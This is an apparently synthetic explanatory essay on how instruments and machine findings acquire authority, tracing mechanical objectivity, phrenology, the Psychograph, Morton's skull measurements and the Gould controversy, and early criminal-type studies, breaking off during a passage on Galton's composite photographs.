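# The authority of machine findings and the history of pseudo-objective trait science

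## How instruments came to stand for objectivity

A machine finding is a claim that an instrument, a program or an AI model has detected a pattern. Many such findings concern traits, which are lasting characteristics ascribed to a person, such as intelligence, honesty or criminality. Physiognomy, the practice of inferring character from the face or body, is far older than such instruments. Erika Mills of the US National Library of Medicine traces it to the ancient world, where it began as a kind of fortune-telling before Greek philosophers and physicians turned it into a method for judging character. The *Physiognomica*, a treatise attributed to followers of Aristotle, explains how to judge personality from a person's expression or resemblance to an animal. From the eighteenth century, physical anthropologists also measured faces and skulls, treated the measurements as signs of intelligence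 and moral character, and ranked races by the results.

Scientists discredited physiognomy in the twentieth century, but people continued to believe that a result is more likely to be true when a device or a fixed procedure produced it. That belief had made the measured form of physiognomy persuasive. A science of traits is pseudo-objective when people trust its procedure because it looks impersonal, rather than because evidence shows that it works.

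A finding has authority when people accept it because of where it came from. A patient who believes a blood test cannot check the chemistry, but the trust is reasonable because laboratories have a long record of accurate results on such tests, and other people have reviewed that record. Problems arise when people extend an instrument's authority from something it measures well to something nobody has shown it can measure.

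### Mechanical objectivity

Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison (1992) argue in *The Image of Objectivity* that scientists began to prize objectivity as something separate from accuracy only in the nineteenth century. Their evidence comes from scientific atlases, the illustrated reference books that taught anatomists, botanists and later radiologists what a typical specimen looks like. The English anatomist William Cheselden published one in 1733. His artists drew skeletons with a camera obscura, a device that projects an image onto a surface for tracing, and he was proud to have chosen every pose and corrected the drawings himself. Galison (2019) explains in *Epistemic Virtues* that if a skeleton was too thin or had a cracked rib, Cheselden wanted the picture to show it without the flaw. Nobody thought this dishonest, because good judgement was what qualified someone to make an atlas.

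By the middle of the nineteenth century scientists had begun to distrust that judgement, their own included. Galison argues that this happened because too many people were exercising it. Once every anatomist published an ideal heart or skull, the versions conflicted, and readers had no way to choose between them. Scientists responded with what Daston and Galison call mechanical objectivity, the aim of letting a procedure or machine produce the result so that no one's judgement enters it.

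Machines such as cameras suited this ideal because they have no theories to defend and do not get bored. The mathematician Charles Babbage recommended machinery as a check "against the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents". In 1878 the French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey, who built devices that traced the pulse and the breath as curves on paper, called such curves the language of the phenomena themselves.

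Scientists were willing to give up some accuracy for mechanical objectivity. When the pathologist Erwin Christeller published an atlas of diseased organs in 1927, he left torn edges and other blemishes visible in his photographs of tissue to prove that he had not altered the images. He conceded that drawings were often better than photographs, but held that only photographs could serve as proof. An objective image, in this sense, could be a worse likeness than a drawing. Mechanical objectivity concerns how a result is produced. It guards against errors caused by the observer's wishes and theories, but not against errors from other causes.

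Daston and Galison write that the promise of images free of interpretation "was never actually made good", and one of their examples comes from physiognomy. In 1878 the English scientist Francis Galton exposed a single photographic plate to the portraits of several criminals in turn, so that their features merged into one face. He thought artists who tried to draw a type were too easily swayed by a few striking cases, and he praised his composites for their mechanical precision. The blending was mechanical, but Galton had decided whose portraits to include and that those people formed a natural group. The camera could not show whether murderers have facial features in common.

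The early history of the X-ray shows how quickly an instrument can acquire authority and how it can come to deserve it. Around 1900, lawyers began to bring X-ray plates into court, and American surgeons feared malpractice suits based on them. The surgeons knew that a small shift of the tube, the plate or the patient could exaggerate a deformity, but the plates looked like photographs, which people assumed were accurate. One doctor wanted sworn witnesses to the placement of the apparatus. Another complained that "usefulness and infallibility are not identical", and expected judges and juries to miss the difference.

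In the same years, the German radiologist Rudolf Grashey was working out when an X-ray image could be trusted. He found that some parts of the body do not show up on an X-ray, and that some marks on the image match nothing found in dissection. He X-rayed a skeleton with metal tags fixed to its parts, which revealed how projection distorts the image. He also collected striking but harmless variants so that doctors would not mistake an unusual healthy bone for a diseased one. This work put human judgement back into the procedure, and it is a large part of why doctors can now reasonably rely on X-rays.

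Galison describes the later ideal as trained judgement, in which people learn through practice to read the output of instruments, and different readers can then reach the same answer. A 1941 atlas of brain-wave recordings called the "seeing eye" the reader's most valuable instrument. AI has raised the question of objectivity again. Astronomers with more galaxy images than they could sort first enlisted hundreds of thousands of volunteers, and some of the astronomers then trained neural networks to do the sorting. The networks agreed with experts where experts had checked, but nobody could find out how they reached their classifications. Galison worries that scientists who turn to AI to solve the problem of objectivity will face a problem of opacity instead. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis, who heard him say so, was not much troubled, because people asked to explain their decisions often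 make up a story too. That is a fair reply, and if neither the expert nor the network can give a trustworthy account of its reasons, the case for believing either has to rest on tests against known answers.

### Numbers and distrust

Daston and Galison describe what scientists feared in themselves, while the historian Theodore Porter looked at outsiders' distrust of experts. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), and more briefly in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), he argues that people insist on numbers and impersonal rules where they do not trust those in charge. A weak or exposed profession therefore has to show its calculations, while a secure elite can rely on its own judgement.

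His best case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. Early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps's figures "on its authority alone", according to the summary of *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. A 1936 law then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could be authorised. Electricity companies and railroads, which disliked competition from public dams and canals, sent representatives to the hearings to challenge the numbers. They asked how the Corps had estimated the freight on a waterway and what interest rate it had assumed. The opponents won few of these disputes, but they made it very hard for the Corps to rely on its own discretion.

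The worst quarrel was over a dam on the Kings River in California, which both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, the irrigation agency, wanted to build. Under a presidential directive, the balance of benefits between flood control and irrigation was to decide which agency got the job. The agencies counted benefits differently and got contradictory results, and the fight lasted more than a decade. It seemed that only a uniform method could prevent another like it, and the government brought in academic economists to apply one.

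Porter finds the same thing in psychology. Statistical tests entered the field largely through parapsychology and educational psychology. Parapsychology needed to appear objective because its claims were so suspect. In education, American schools were sorting hundreds of thousands of pupils at the time, and scores reassured parents who might not have trusted a teacher's judgment.

Porter's argument is about why people adopt numbers, and it does not show that the numbers are wrong. He grants that psychologists also had good scientific reasons to use statistics, since they were studying whole populations. Distrust can be a good reason for rules, too. Porter asks readers to imagine a tax system in which wise officials simply told each citizen what to pay. The officials might do a better job than the tax code, but people would soon suspect them of abusing their power. His cases show, more narrowly,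 that a uniform method can settle a dispute without producing a good figure. Such a method would have ended the two agencies' quarrel over the Kings River dam by giving them the same figure.

### Reliability and validity

Specialists in measurement call this the difference between reliability, which is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity, which is how far it captures what it is said to measure. In 1927 the American psychologist Truman Kelley defined the problem of validity as "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure", a line quoted in *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*.

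Take a bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much. Someone who weighs 70 kg steps on it three times and sees 75.1, 74.9 and 75.0. The scale is reliable, and as a measure of that person's weight it is wrong every time. One can write any reading as

reading = true value + constant error + random error

Repeating the measurement reduces only the random error. If that error is typically half a kilogram, the average of a hundred weighings will typically differ from 75 by only about a twentieth of a kilogram. A bigger sample and a stricter procedure make the average look better without bringing it closer to the true weight of 70.

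The same scale still works for tracking changes in weight. If it showed 75 kg last month and shows 73 kg today, its owner has lost about two kilograms, because the constant error cancels. Whether an instrument is valid therefore depends on what its readings are used for.

A constant error is also easy to correct once someone knows about it. If a scale shows 25 kg for a 20 kg weight, its user can subtract five from later readings. Nineteenth-century astronomers made a similar correction for people. Observers pressed a button when a star crossed a wire in the telescope, and an eager observer habitually pressed sooner than a cautious one. The difference was steady enough for astronomers to adjust each person's times to those of a standard observer, and they called this adjustment the personal equation.

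Researchers can check a scale against a 20 kg weight, but they have no such standard for traits like honesty. To test an honesty detector, they use substitutes such as a criminal conviction, a supervisor's rating or a questionnaire, each of which is itself a measurement with its own errors. A machine that matches the substitute perfectly will reproduce those errors.

### From a reading to a decision

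Several steps separate an instrument from anything done to a person. Suppose a firm films its job applicants and has software score their faces. The camera and software produce a reading, such as the width of the mouth and the set of the brows in a frame of video. The firm then finds a pattern among its present staff, in which people with certain combinations of these measurements got better ratings from their managers. Somebody gives this pattern the name of a trait, "conscientiousness". The firm uses it to conclude that a particular applicant is not conscientious, and sends that applicant a rejection letter.

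The instrument may be excellent at the first of these links, with sharp video and measurements correct to the pixel. The later links depend on people, who chose the staff, trusted the managers' ratings, picked the word "conscientiousness" and decided that a tendency in a group was reason enough to reject an individual. Good callipers could measure a skull accurately, but phrenologists still had to infer character from its shape. Similarly, a polygraph, or lie detector, can record a pulse faithfully, but an examiner has to interpret whether it indicates a lie.

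Uncertainty also builds up with each inference from the reading. Even if the reading is certain, there may be a 90% chance that the pattern is real, a 90% chance that a real pattern marks the trait, and a 90% chance that, if it does, this applicant has the trait. The chance that all three hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With 70% at each step, it falls to about 34%, even with an equally sharp camera. Whether to act on 73% depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who would suffer it.

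Errors can enter the data before there is a pattern to interpret. In *Our touching faith in numbers*, Porter gives the example of Covid-19 counts, which a government could lower by testing fewer people. He thinks numerical data may be all the more misleading because they seem basic and unfiltered.

Thermometers, clocks and blood tests still deserve the belief they get, and so do many systems that analyze the body. Mills mentions computer vision that helps doctors spot polyps during an endoscopy. Like the face-scoring software, it draws conclusions from a person's body, but a doctor can check the finding by removing the polyp and looking at it under a microscope. The firm has no comparable way to check a finding of low conscientiousness. Both procedures are impersonal, so impersonality cannot be what separates them.

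Someone who has to judge a machine finding can work along the chain with a few questions. They are best asked in this order, since a bad answer to an early one often settles the matter:

1. Does the measurement bear on the trait at all?
2. Whom did the researchers label as having the trait, and with whom did they compare them?
3. What is the machine responding to?
4. What does the stated accuracy mean for one person?
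5. How many analyses did somebody try before reporting this one?
6. Has anyone tested the machine where the answer is already known?
7. How should an AI adviser, meaning an AI system that gives people information or recommendations on which they may act, report the finding, and what will readers do with it?
8. What may anyone use the finding for?

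## Does the measurement bear on the trait? Phrenology and skull measurement

An accurate reading is evidence of a trait only if what is measured has some connection with that trait. Phrenology, the practice of judging character from the bumps of the skull, failed because the bumps have no such connection with character, so better measurement would not have helped. The anatomists who measured the capacity of whole skulls in the same century are a harder case. Their figures were mostly accurate, but two of the anatomists drew opposite conclusions about race and intelligence from nearly the same results.

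### Gall's system

Franz Joseph Gall qualified as a doctor in 1785 and opened a practice in a fashionable part of Vienna. According to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, he spent some of his earnings on research towards a new, empirical science of humankind. In 1796, still without an academic post, he began lecturing on the doctrine that made him famous. His assistant, Johann Gaspar Spurzheim, later took it to Britain and America and popularised the name phrenology.

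The Victorian Web, a reference site on the nineteenth century, breaks Gall's system into six claims, which run as follows:

1. The brain is the organ of the mind.
2. The mind consists of many separate faculties, which people are born with.
3. Each faculty has its own place, or "organ", in the brain.
4. Other things being equal, a bigger organ is a more powerful one.
5. The growth of the various organs gives the brain its shape.
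6. The skull takes its shape from the brain, so someone who examines the skull can learn how strong each faculty is.

Gall counted 27 faculties. He thought humans shared 19 of them with animals and that the other eight, including poetic ability and the religious instinct, were unique to humans. He put the feelings at the back of the head and the intellect at the front, according to *Johann Gaspar Spurzheim*, a short biography of Gall's assistant.

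Some of phrenology's claims have held up. Neuroscientists agree that the brain is the organ of the mind and that some mental functions depend on particular regions. In the 1860s and 1870s the anatomists Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke studied patients with brain damage and traced language to areas roughly around the ear. Phrenologists had put the organ of language below the eye. But a phrenologist touches only the outside of the head, and to infer someone's character from that, he needs all six claims to be true and a correct map of which faculty lies where.

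Phrenologists based their map of the skull on stereotypes. Oiwi Parker Jones and two colleagues at Oxford, who tested phrenology, describe how phrenologists found the organ of "Amativeness", or sexual feeling, by probing the heads of "emotional" young women and recent widows. To find the organ of "Combativeness", they looked for flat places on the heads of "Hindoos and Ceylonese", whom they took to be peaceable.

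A nineteenth-century critic described the flaw in this method in *Phrenology and Character*. Gall usually chose a person with a strong characteristic, looked for a prominent place on the head, and treated further cases of the same kind as confirmation. He did not check whether the two occurred together more often than they would by chance. Suppose one head in five has a bump at a certain spot, whatever the person's temperament. A phrenologist who examines 50 quarrelsome people will find about ten with the bump, and he can collect casts of their heads as evidence. He would find about as many among 50 placid people, but his method gives him no reason to look.

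Gall had little trouble explaining heads that did not fit his system. *An Account of Dr. Gall's System of Craniology*, a report from his own time, describes his visit with Spurzheim to the prison at Torgau, in Germany. In the prisons of Berlin they had mostly seen dejected and distorted heads, but at Torgau they found only four such heads. Gall was surprised, the reporter wrote, at how many of the inmates were there for sexual offences, which Austria and Prussia punished less severely. This implied that the well-formed men were in prison because of the local law. Another prisoner, serving time for seditious speeches and obstinacy, had a prominent upper back part of the skull, where Gall placed steadiness and the desire for glory. Gall asked him at first sight why he had resisted his superiors so stubbornly. Gall also said that an early education and a careful choice of profession might have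 helped the four men with bad heads.

So a person could commit crimes with a good head or avoid them with a bad one. The words "other things being equal" in the fourth claim allowed for this, since a phrenologist could always find something unequal, such as the person's upbringing or the strength of a rival organ. The number of organs also made matches easier to find. Suppose that each of the 27 is prominent in one head in ten, independently of the others. The chance that a head has at least one prominent organ is then 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94%. If a phrenologist accepts any of five organs as an explanation of a particular offence, he will find a match in 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of heads by luck alone. A visitor who saw several such matches would have been impressed.

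Many contemporaries were not convinced by phrenology. In 1815 a reviewer in the *Edinburgh Review* dismissed it as quackery from beginning to end, and by 1842 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* described it as a pretended science. Phrenology nevertheless continued to make money for another ninety years.

### The Psychograph

In 1901 Henry C. Lavery of Superior, Wisconsin, became certain that phrenology was true, and he spent the next 26 years trying to build a machine based on it. Bob McCoy, curator of a museum of questionable medical devices, tells the story in *A Brief History of Phrenology & The Psycograph*. Lavery's partner, Frank White, sold his shares in 3M, then a local sandpaper maker, and invested his life savings of $39,000. They announced the machine in January 1931.

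A customer sat while an operator lowered a metal helmet over his head. The helmet had 32 probes, one for each faculty on Lavery's list, and each probe closed one of five electrical contacts depending on how it met the skull. When the operator pulled a lever, a motor-driven belt stamped out a sentence for each faculty, graded from "deficient" to "very superior". The machine had 1,954 parts and held 160 sentences. These could combine in 5³² ways, or about 2.3 × 10²², so hardly any two customers would have received the same report.

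Lavery's patent for an *Anatomical Measuring and Recording Machine* (1933) describes a careful method of measurement. The operator aligned the helmet with the customer's ears, the bridge of the nose and the back of the skull. Linkages then shifted all the contacts in proportion, so that large and small heads of the same shape would get the same scores. Lavery wrote that his main aim was to measure each zone more accurately than anyone had before, and to print a permanent record automatically. He took the connection between the zones and character as given, referring to "the proven facts of localized mental and emotional faculties."

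If the machine worked as Lavery described, it would have been far more reliable than a phrenologist's fingers. But that reliability was useful only if phrenology was true, and every part of the machine was designed on the assumption that it was. The readings also still depended partly on human judgement because, according to the patent, an operator could adjust each probe by hand and would often need to.

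The company built 33 machines and leased them for $2,000 down and $35 a month. Theatres and department stores used them to draw crowds during the Depression, and two promoters with a booth at the 1934 world's fair in Chicago made $200,000. The company closed in the mid-1930s as customers grew sceptical and income fell.

### A test on 5,724 heads

Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018) ran the first test of phrenology with a large sample and modern methods, partly as a joke, in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*. They used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the first 5,724 people whose brains were scanned for the UK Biobank, a very large British health study. The participants were 45 to 78 years old. Researchers normally remove everything but the brain from such scans, but the team kept the outer surface of the head. They aligned all the heads to a common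 template and calculated how sharply the scalp curved at each of 40,962 points, averaging over patches about half as wide as a fingertip.

The researchers then used answers and test results from the Biobank as stand-ins for 23 of Gall's 27 faculties. The number of sexual partners stood for Amativeness, beef consumption for Destructiveness, the number of vehicles in the household for Acquisitiveness, and being a scientist for Cunning. Too few participants had the chosen occupations, so the researchers dropped nearly half of the faculties, leaving about a dozen for the final analysis. They adjusted for age and sex, and corrected for the many places on the scalp where a pattern could appear by chance. They found no statistically significant link between any of the remaining faculties and any part of the head, and suggest that an accurate phrenological bust would be blank.

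Phrenologists could object to the measures, which the researchers admit they chose in a spirit of mirth. Eating beef is a poor test of a destructive nature. But the sample was large enough to make the result informative about the things the study did measure. With 5,724 people, two unrelated quantities will typically show a correlation of about 0.013 by chance (one divided by the square root of the sample size). If a bump accounted for just 1% of the variation in, say, beef-eating, the correlation would be 0.1, more than seven times as large, and the analysis would almost certainly have detected it.

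Parker Jones and colleagues also tested Gall's sixth claim directly, in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of questionnaire items. They compared the curve of the scalp at each point with how tightly the cortex, the brain's outer layer, folds beneath it. Even where the relationship was strongest, around the face, it accounted for no more than 2.5% of the variation in the scalp, and the researchers suspected an artefact there. If the outside of the head indicates so little about the shape of the brain beneath, it could not show the size of Gall's organs even if they existed.

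They thought the idea had been plausible enough to need testing. Hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, can enlarge the head and impair the mind, and good childhood nutrition might improve both skull growth and test scores.

### Is face-reading software phrenology?

Critics of software that infers character from faces often call it phrenology. The philosopher Catherine Stinson doubts that the comparison helps them. In an essay first published by the magazine *Aeon* in 2020 and reprinted by The Next Web as *What facial recognition and the racist pseudoscience of phrenology have in common* (2021), she asks whether the critics mean that the software does not work or that using it would be wrong even if it did.

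The history does not settle the matter, because many people rejected phrenology for reasons that hardly anyone would accept now. Some opponents thought it heretical to divide the mind into parts, since this called the unity of the soul into question. The most influential experiments against phrenology came from the French physician Jean Pierre Flourens, who damaged the brains of rabbits and pigeons and concluded that mental functions are spread throughout the brain. Later researchers discredited those results. The *Edinburgh Review*'s 1815 critic made a similar mistake, arguing that people had lost pieces from almost every part of the brain with no effect on their intellect. Stinson writes that few people at the time saw a serious moral problem in judging someone's character by the shape of their head.

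Her objection to the software is mainly about harm. Scientists who still pursue cold fusion may be wasting their time, but people who revive physiognomy can hurt those whom the police already watch most closely. She thinks critics would do better to explain this than to call their opponents by an old name. Bunk's *Algorithms Associating Appearance and Criminality Have a Dark Past*, which reprints the opening of the essay, introduces it with a line calling the analogy a dead end, a stronger claim than any she makes in her conclusions.

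She is right that the label is not an argument, and there is another reason to be careful with it. Phrenologists made a definite claim about how the brain shapes the skull, which Parker Jones and colleagues could refute. The makers of a face-reading model usually offer no theory. They say that the model has found a pattern in photographs, and a study of scalps cannot show that it has not. Someone who dismisses the model as phrenology may never find out where it went wrong, which is often in the choice of photographs.

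Stinson also argues that if faces revealed criminality, the many people who have looked for a connection would presumably have found one by now. This is a reason to expect little from the next attempt, but a weak reason to skip the test, since a new instrument can sometimes detect what an older one missed. Lavery built a precise phrenology machine without checking that skull shape was connected to character, and a firm that scores job applicants' faces for conscientiousness may have made the same mistake. The comparison supports a more limited conclusion, that it is fair to ask the firm for evidence that faces reveal conscientiousness before considering the quality of its cameras.

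### Morton's skulls

The phrenologist George Combe lent skulls to the Philadelphia physician Samuel George Morton and wrote an appendix to Morton's 1839 book, *Crania Americana*. Morton was more interested in the size of the brain than in its bumps, and he went on to collect about a thousand skulls from around the world. He believed that the human races were separate species. *The fault in his seeds* (Mitchell, 2018) describes how his admirers in the "American School of Ethnology" promoted scientific racism up to the American Civil War, with lasting influence in America and Europe.

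Morton filled the brain cavity of each skull with white pepper seed, then poured out the seed and measured its volume in cubic inches. He sorted the skulls into five races and published the average for each. The averages were 87 cubic inches for Caucasians, 83 for Mongolians, 81 for Malays, 80 for Native Americans and 78 for Africans.

The seeds were light, uneven in size and easy to compress, so the same skull could give quite different results. Morton also found mistakes by an assistant who had done some of the measuring. He remeasured the skulls with lead shot, did all the work himself, and could repeat a measurement to within a cubic inch. His final averages, in 1849, were 92 cubic inches for Caucasians, 85 for Malays, 83 for Africans and 79 for Native Americans.

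In 1978 the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Science* that Morton had biased his results without knowing it, and he repeated the charge in his bestselling book *The Mismeasure of Man*. Gould never handled the skulls. He accepted the lead-shot figures as accurate and used them to check the seed figures. From seed to shot, the average measured capacity rose by 1.8 cubic inches for Caucasian skulls, 2.2 for Native American skulls and 5.4 for African skulls.

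Gould reasoned that if seed gave lower readings than shot, the change should have been about the same for every group of skulls. He suspected that Morton had packed the seed hard into Caucasian skulls and filled African ones lightly. He wrote that this was easy to picture, and that Morton could have done it without knowing. Lead shot does not compress, so the bias would have disappeared when Morton switched to shot.

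### The remeasurement and the replies

Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls whose capacity Morton had published. Only seven of his shot measurements, about 2%, differed significantly from theirs. These errors did not favour Caucasians, and two of the three largest overestimates were of skulls Morton had classed as "Negro". The team concluded that Morton had not manipulated his data.

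They also found several mistakes in Gould's account. Gould said that Morton concealed the large skulls of some Native American peoples by never reporting their averages separately. Morton reported such averages at least 12 times in *Crania Americana*, and remarked that the Iroquois came close to the Caucasian figure. Gould also wrote that Morton's Native American average "plummeted" between 1839 and 1849, but it fell by only 0.3 cubic inches.

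Newspapers reported that Lewis and colleagues had refuted Gould, but the philosopher Michael Weisberg (2014), in *Remeasuring man*, judged most of Gould's arguments sound, while accepting that he had made errors and overstated his case. Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, then pointed out that the new measurements could not test Gould's main charge, that the seed figures were biased, because they showed only that the shot figures were good, which Gould had already claimed. When the journal invited Lewis and colleagues to reply, they declined and referred readers to their original paper.

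That point is decisive about the remeasurement, but it leaves open whether Gould was right about the seed. Lewis and colleagues argued separately that seed measurements were simply erratic, since individual Native American skulls had changed by anything from a loss of 10 cubic inches to a gain of 12 between Morton's two measurements. In *Gould on Morton, Redux*, Kaplan, Pigliucci and Banta (2015) tested whether erratic measurement was enough to explain the African figure. They repeatedly drew 18 skulls at random from the Native American ones that Morton had measured both ways and calculated the average change each time. It exceeded five cubic inches in far fewer than 1% of the draws.

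The difference could also have come from a change in which skulls were measured. Morton had borrowed many of the skulls he measured in 1839 and never saw them again. Gould's 5.4 came from comparing the seed average of 29 African skulls with the shot average of the 18 that he believed Morton had remeasured. If the other 11 were small, leaving them out would have raised the average even without bias.

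It is possible to work out how small they would have to be. The 18 skulls averaged 78 + 5.4 = 83.4 cubic inches with shot. Suppose that seed gave readings 2.2 too low for everyone, as it did for Native Americans. The 18 would then have averaged 81.2 with seed. For all 29 to average 78, the remaining 11 must have averaged

(29 × 78 − 18 × 81.2) ÷ 11 ≈ 72.8

which is more than eight cubic inches below the others. The gap between Morton's highest and lowest races in 1839 was nine. Gould considered this explanation and thought it far-fetched. It was hard to say more without the seed measurements of individual African skulls, which Morton had not published.

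Mitchell later found seed measurements that Morton had written by hand in his own copy of his 1840 catalogue. The notes had sat in a Philadelphia archive without anyone mentioning them in print. They cover at least 51 skulls, and Morton later published shot measurements for 42 of these, so Mitchell could compare the two methods skull by skull. The shot measurements were larger by an average of 3.4 cubic inches for the 22 Caucasian skulls and 1.9 for the five African skulls. Gould had inferred that the African skulls gained more, but none of these five gained more than four cubic inches.

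Five skulls is a small sample, and between about 28% and 80% of the seed figures for each group other than Native Americans are still missing. Mitchell grants that Gould's claim may still be right. But the only direct evidence now goes against it, and Mitchell thinks the borrowed skulls are the more likely explanation. He adds that if the seed measurements were biased, Morton's assistant must have shared the bias.

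### Whose average?

Bias can also enter after the skulls have been measured. In his 1849 tables, Morton sensibly declined to give one average for all Caucasians, because the small Hindu and Egyptian skulls would have outweighed the Germanic ones. But he did give one for Native Americans, and it included many small Peruvian skulls. Weisberg objects that this made the Native American figure look smaller, and the Caucasian figure bigger, than a consistent rule would have.

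Gould averaged each people separately and then averaged those averages, which gave Native Americans 86 cubic inches instead of Morton's 79. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that Gould had left out skulls that Morton had not previously measured with seed, and that he had not applied this rule to any other group. Without the rule, his method gives about 83. All three numbers came from the same collection, and none required misreading a measurement.

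Kaplan and colleagues think the search for the right figure was a mistake. They compare it with asking for the average height of a kind of tree that has two species, one common and one rare. Someone who wants the height of a typical tree should count every tree, while someone comparing species should give each species equal weight. Someone choosing a tree to plant outside a house has a different question. Morton never settled on a question. His skulls came from graves, cemeteries and whoever would send him one, so they were not a fair sample of any people, and his races were not populations that biologists would recognise. His "Negro Group", for instance, put Australian Aboriginals together with Africans. Kaplan and colleagues think no statistical method can extract an answer about human populations from such a collection, and that Gould was wrong to offer a better answer.

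### Tiedemann's ranges

Three years before *Crania Americana*, the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann published the first study of this kind in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*. He filled 248 skulls with millet seed and weighed the seed. He listed every skull but never calculated an average for any race. Mitchell later calculated these averages, and the table shows them beside those Morton published in 1839.

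| Group | Skulls (Tiedemann) | Mean, ounces | Smallest | Largest | Morton's mean, cubic inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 117 | 39.59 | 27.81 | 57.49 | 87 |
| American | 27 | 39.15 | 31.84 | 59.00 | 80 |
| Malay | 43 | 38.56 | 19.35 | 49.22 | 81 |
| Mongolian | 20 | 38.41 | 25.04 | 49.17 | 83 |
| African | 41 | 37.17 | 24.96 | 54.32 | 78 |

The two rankings have the same top and bottom and differ only in the order of Americans and Mongolians. The gap between top and bottom was about 6% of the Caucasian average for Tiedemann, compared with 10% for Morton. A year later, Tiedemann published measurements of a larger set of 489 skulls, in which Malays fell just below Africans.

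Morton inferred a hierarchy from averages like these, while Tiedemann compared the smallest and largest skulls in each group. The largest African skull held almost twice as much seed as the smallest Caucasian one, and the ranges overlapped almost entirely. Tiedemann concluded that "neither anatomy nor physiology can justify our placing them beneath the Europeans" in moral or intellectual terms. After his tables of measurements, he condemned the slave trade and praised Britain for abolishing slavery in 1833. Morton ended an 1844 book on Egyptian skulls by remarking that Africans had been servants and slaves in ancient times too.

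Neither man explained his choice of statistic, and Mitchell suspects that neither noticed he was making one. An average can hide how much individuals differ. A range tends to widen as more skulls are measured, and two groups' ranges can overlap even when their averages differ a good deal, as they do for the heights of men and women. The overlap Tiedemann found therefore does not prove that the averages were equal.

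Morton's data are more informative about individuals, who are the people anyone would judge by such a finding. Kaplan and colleagues analysed his shot data and found that the variance between individual skulls was 44 times the variance between his races. Suppose someone has to guess which of two skulls is larger, and the skulls come from two races whose averages differ by a typical amount. If sizes within each race follow a bell curve, always choosing the skull from the race with the higher average would be right roughly 56 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

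Neither Morton nor Tiedemann had tested the intelligence of anyone whose skull he measured. Morton took his opinions about the minds of different races from travellers' reports and histories, and Mitchell notes that those opinions closely match his ranking of skulls. Historians disagree about how far Morton himself equated skull size with intelligence. Lewis and colleagues doubt that he did, and Kaplan and colleagues think his intentions are unclear. Many of his readers made the connection regardless, and he sent his major works to John Calhoun, one of slavery's leading defenders in American politics.

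Tiedemann relied on the same unproven connection, arguing from similar brains to similar minds, so a wider gap between his groups would have left him without an argument. Yet a real difference in average skull capacity could have nothing to do with intellect. Lewis and colleagues note that the averages of human populations seem to depend largely on climate, and that Native American peoples, who lived from the Arctic to the far south, cover the full range. The Haitian anthropologist Anténor Firmin wrote in 1885 that the future would bring ever more convincing proof that Tiedemann was right. Tiedemann was right about equality, but measuring skulls with millet seed did not give good evidence for it.

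Errors in measurement are easier to guard against than errors made afterward. Gould looked for measurement errors in Morton's work and may well have been wrong about them, but the choices that mattered came after the measuring, and an AI agent with correct numbers can go wrong at that stage too. Accurate measurements can even make matters worse if people take them as support for everything an author has said about the numbers. Users of the white supremacist website Stormfront celebrated the 2011 remeasurement as a vindication. Writers who believe that skull size explains racial differences in intelligence had already been citing Morton, and in 2003 two of them wrote that his results "have stood the test of time". That is more or less true of the skull volumes he measured, but he had no results about intelligence.

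## Who was labelled, and compared with whom? The search for a criminal type

Morton's final measurements were accurate, but he had sorted the skulls into races himself, and his conclusions depended on that sorting. Anyone who looks for a trait by comparing two groups of people faces the same problem. Someone has to decide who goes into each group, and a pattern that separates the groups shows only that the people chosen for one differ from the people chosen for the other. That difference may have nothing to do with the trait one group was named for.

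*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical collection of photographs in which every criminal wears a black hat and everyone else wears a white one. A program trained on the collection could learn to sort the photographs perfectly by hat colour, but it would be useless for detecting criminals. Hat colour is a confound, meaning a difference between the groups, other than the trait being studied, that can produce the pattern.

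People have been looking for a visible criminal type since the 1870s, and the confounds in their studies have usually not been obvious. Their results also depend on the label, the category attached to each person or photograph, such as "convicted" or "not convicted".

### Lombroso's born criminal

The Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso studied the anatomy of hundreds of criminals and argued in 1876 that some people are born criminals. Undark's *Facing Facts* describes his view that they were throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution, recognisable by features such as a sloping forehead or a lopsided face.

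Lombroso worked by eye, without measuring instruments. According to *Pioneers in Criminology XIV* (Driver, 1957), he counted any marked departure from the average as an anomaly, and took a person's anomalies as a sign of how far his morals had gone astray. But almost any head will have some anomaly, as with Gall's organs, so anomalies in prisoners mean little unless they are rarer outside prison. Later scientists rejected Lombroso's work because he had no valid comparison group.

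Lombroso did once propose a proper comparison, as his daughter, Lombroso-Ferrero, recounts in the 1914 symposium *Charles Goring's The English Convict*. At a congress in Paris in 1889, he suggested that a committee of his supporters and opponents examine 100 born criminals, 100 people with criminal tendencies and 100 normal people. If the groups turned out the same, he would retract his theory. The congress agreed, but the committee never did the work, on the ground that nobody could sort people into the three classes with absolute accuracy. Lombroso was so angry that he stayed away from the next congress.

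This was a serious objection, though Lombroso-Ferrero calls it a pretext. To test whether born criminals have distinctive bodies, the committee needed a way to identify them without relying on their bodies. A prison record would not have been enough, since the plan separated born criminals from people who merely had criminal tendencies.

### What Galton concluded from his composites

Galton also searched for criminal types by blending several criminals' portraits into one composite photograph. Edmund Du Cane, the Director-General of Prisons, had given him a large collection of convicts' portraits. Galton hung the portraits for each composite on a pair of pins so that the eyes lined up, and gave each an equal share of the exposure. Features common to most of the faces came out dark and sharp, while individual peculiarities left hardly a trace.

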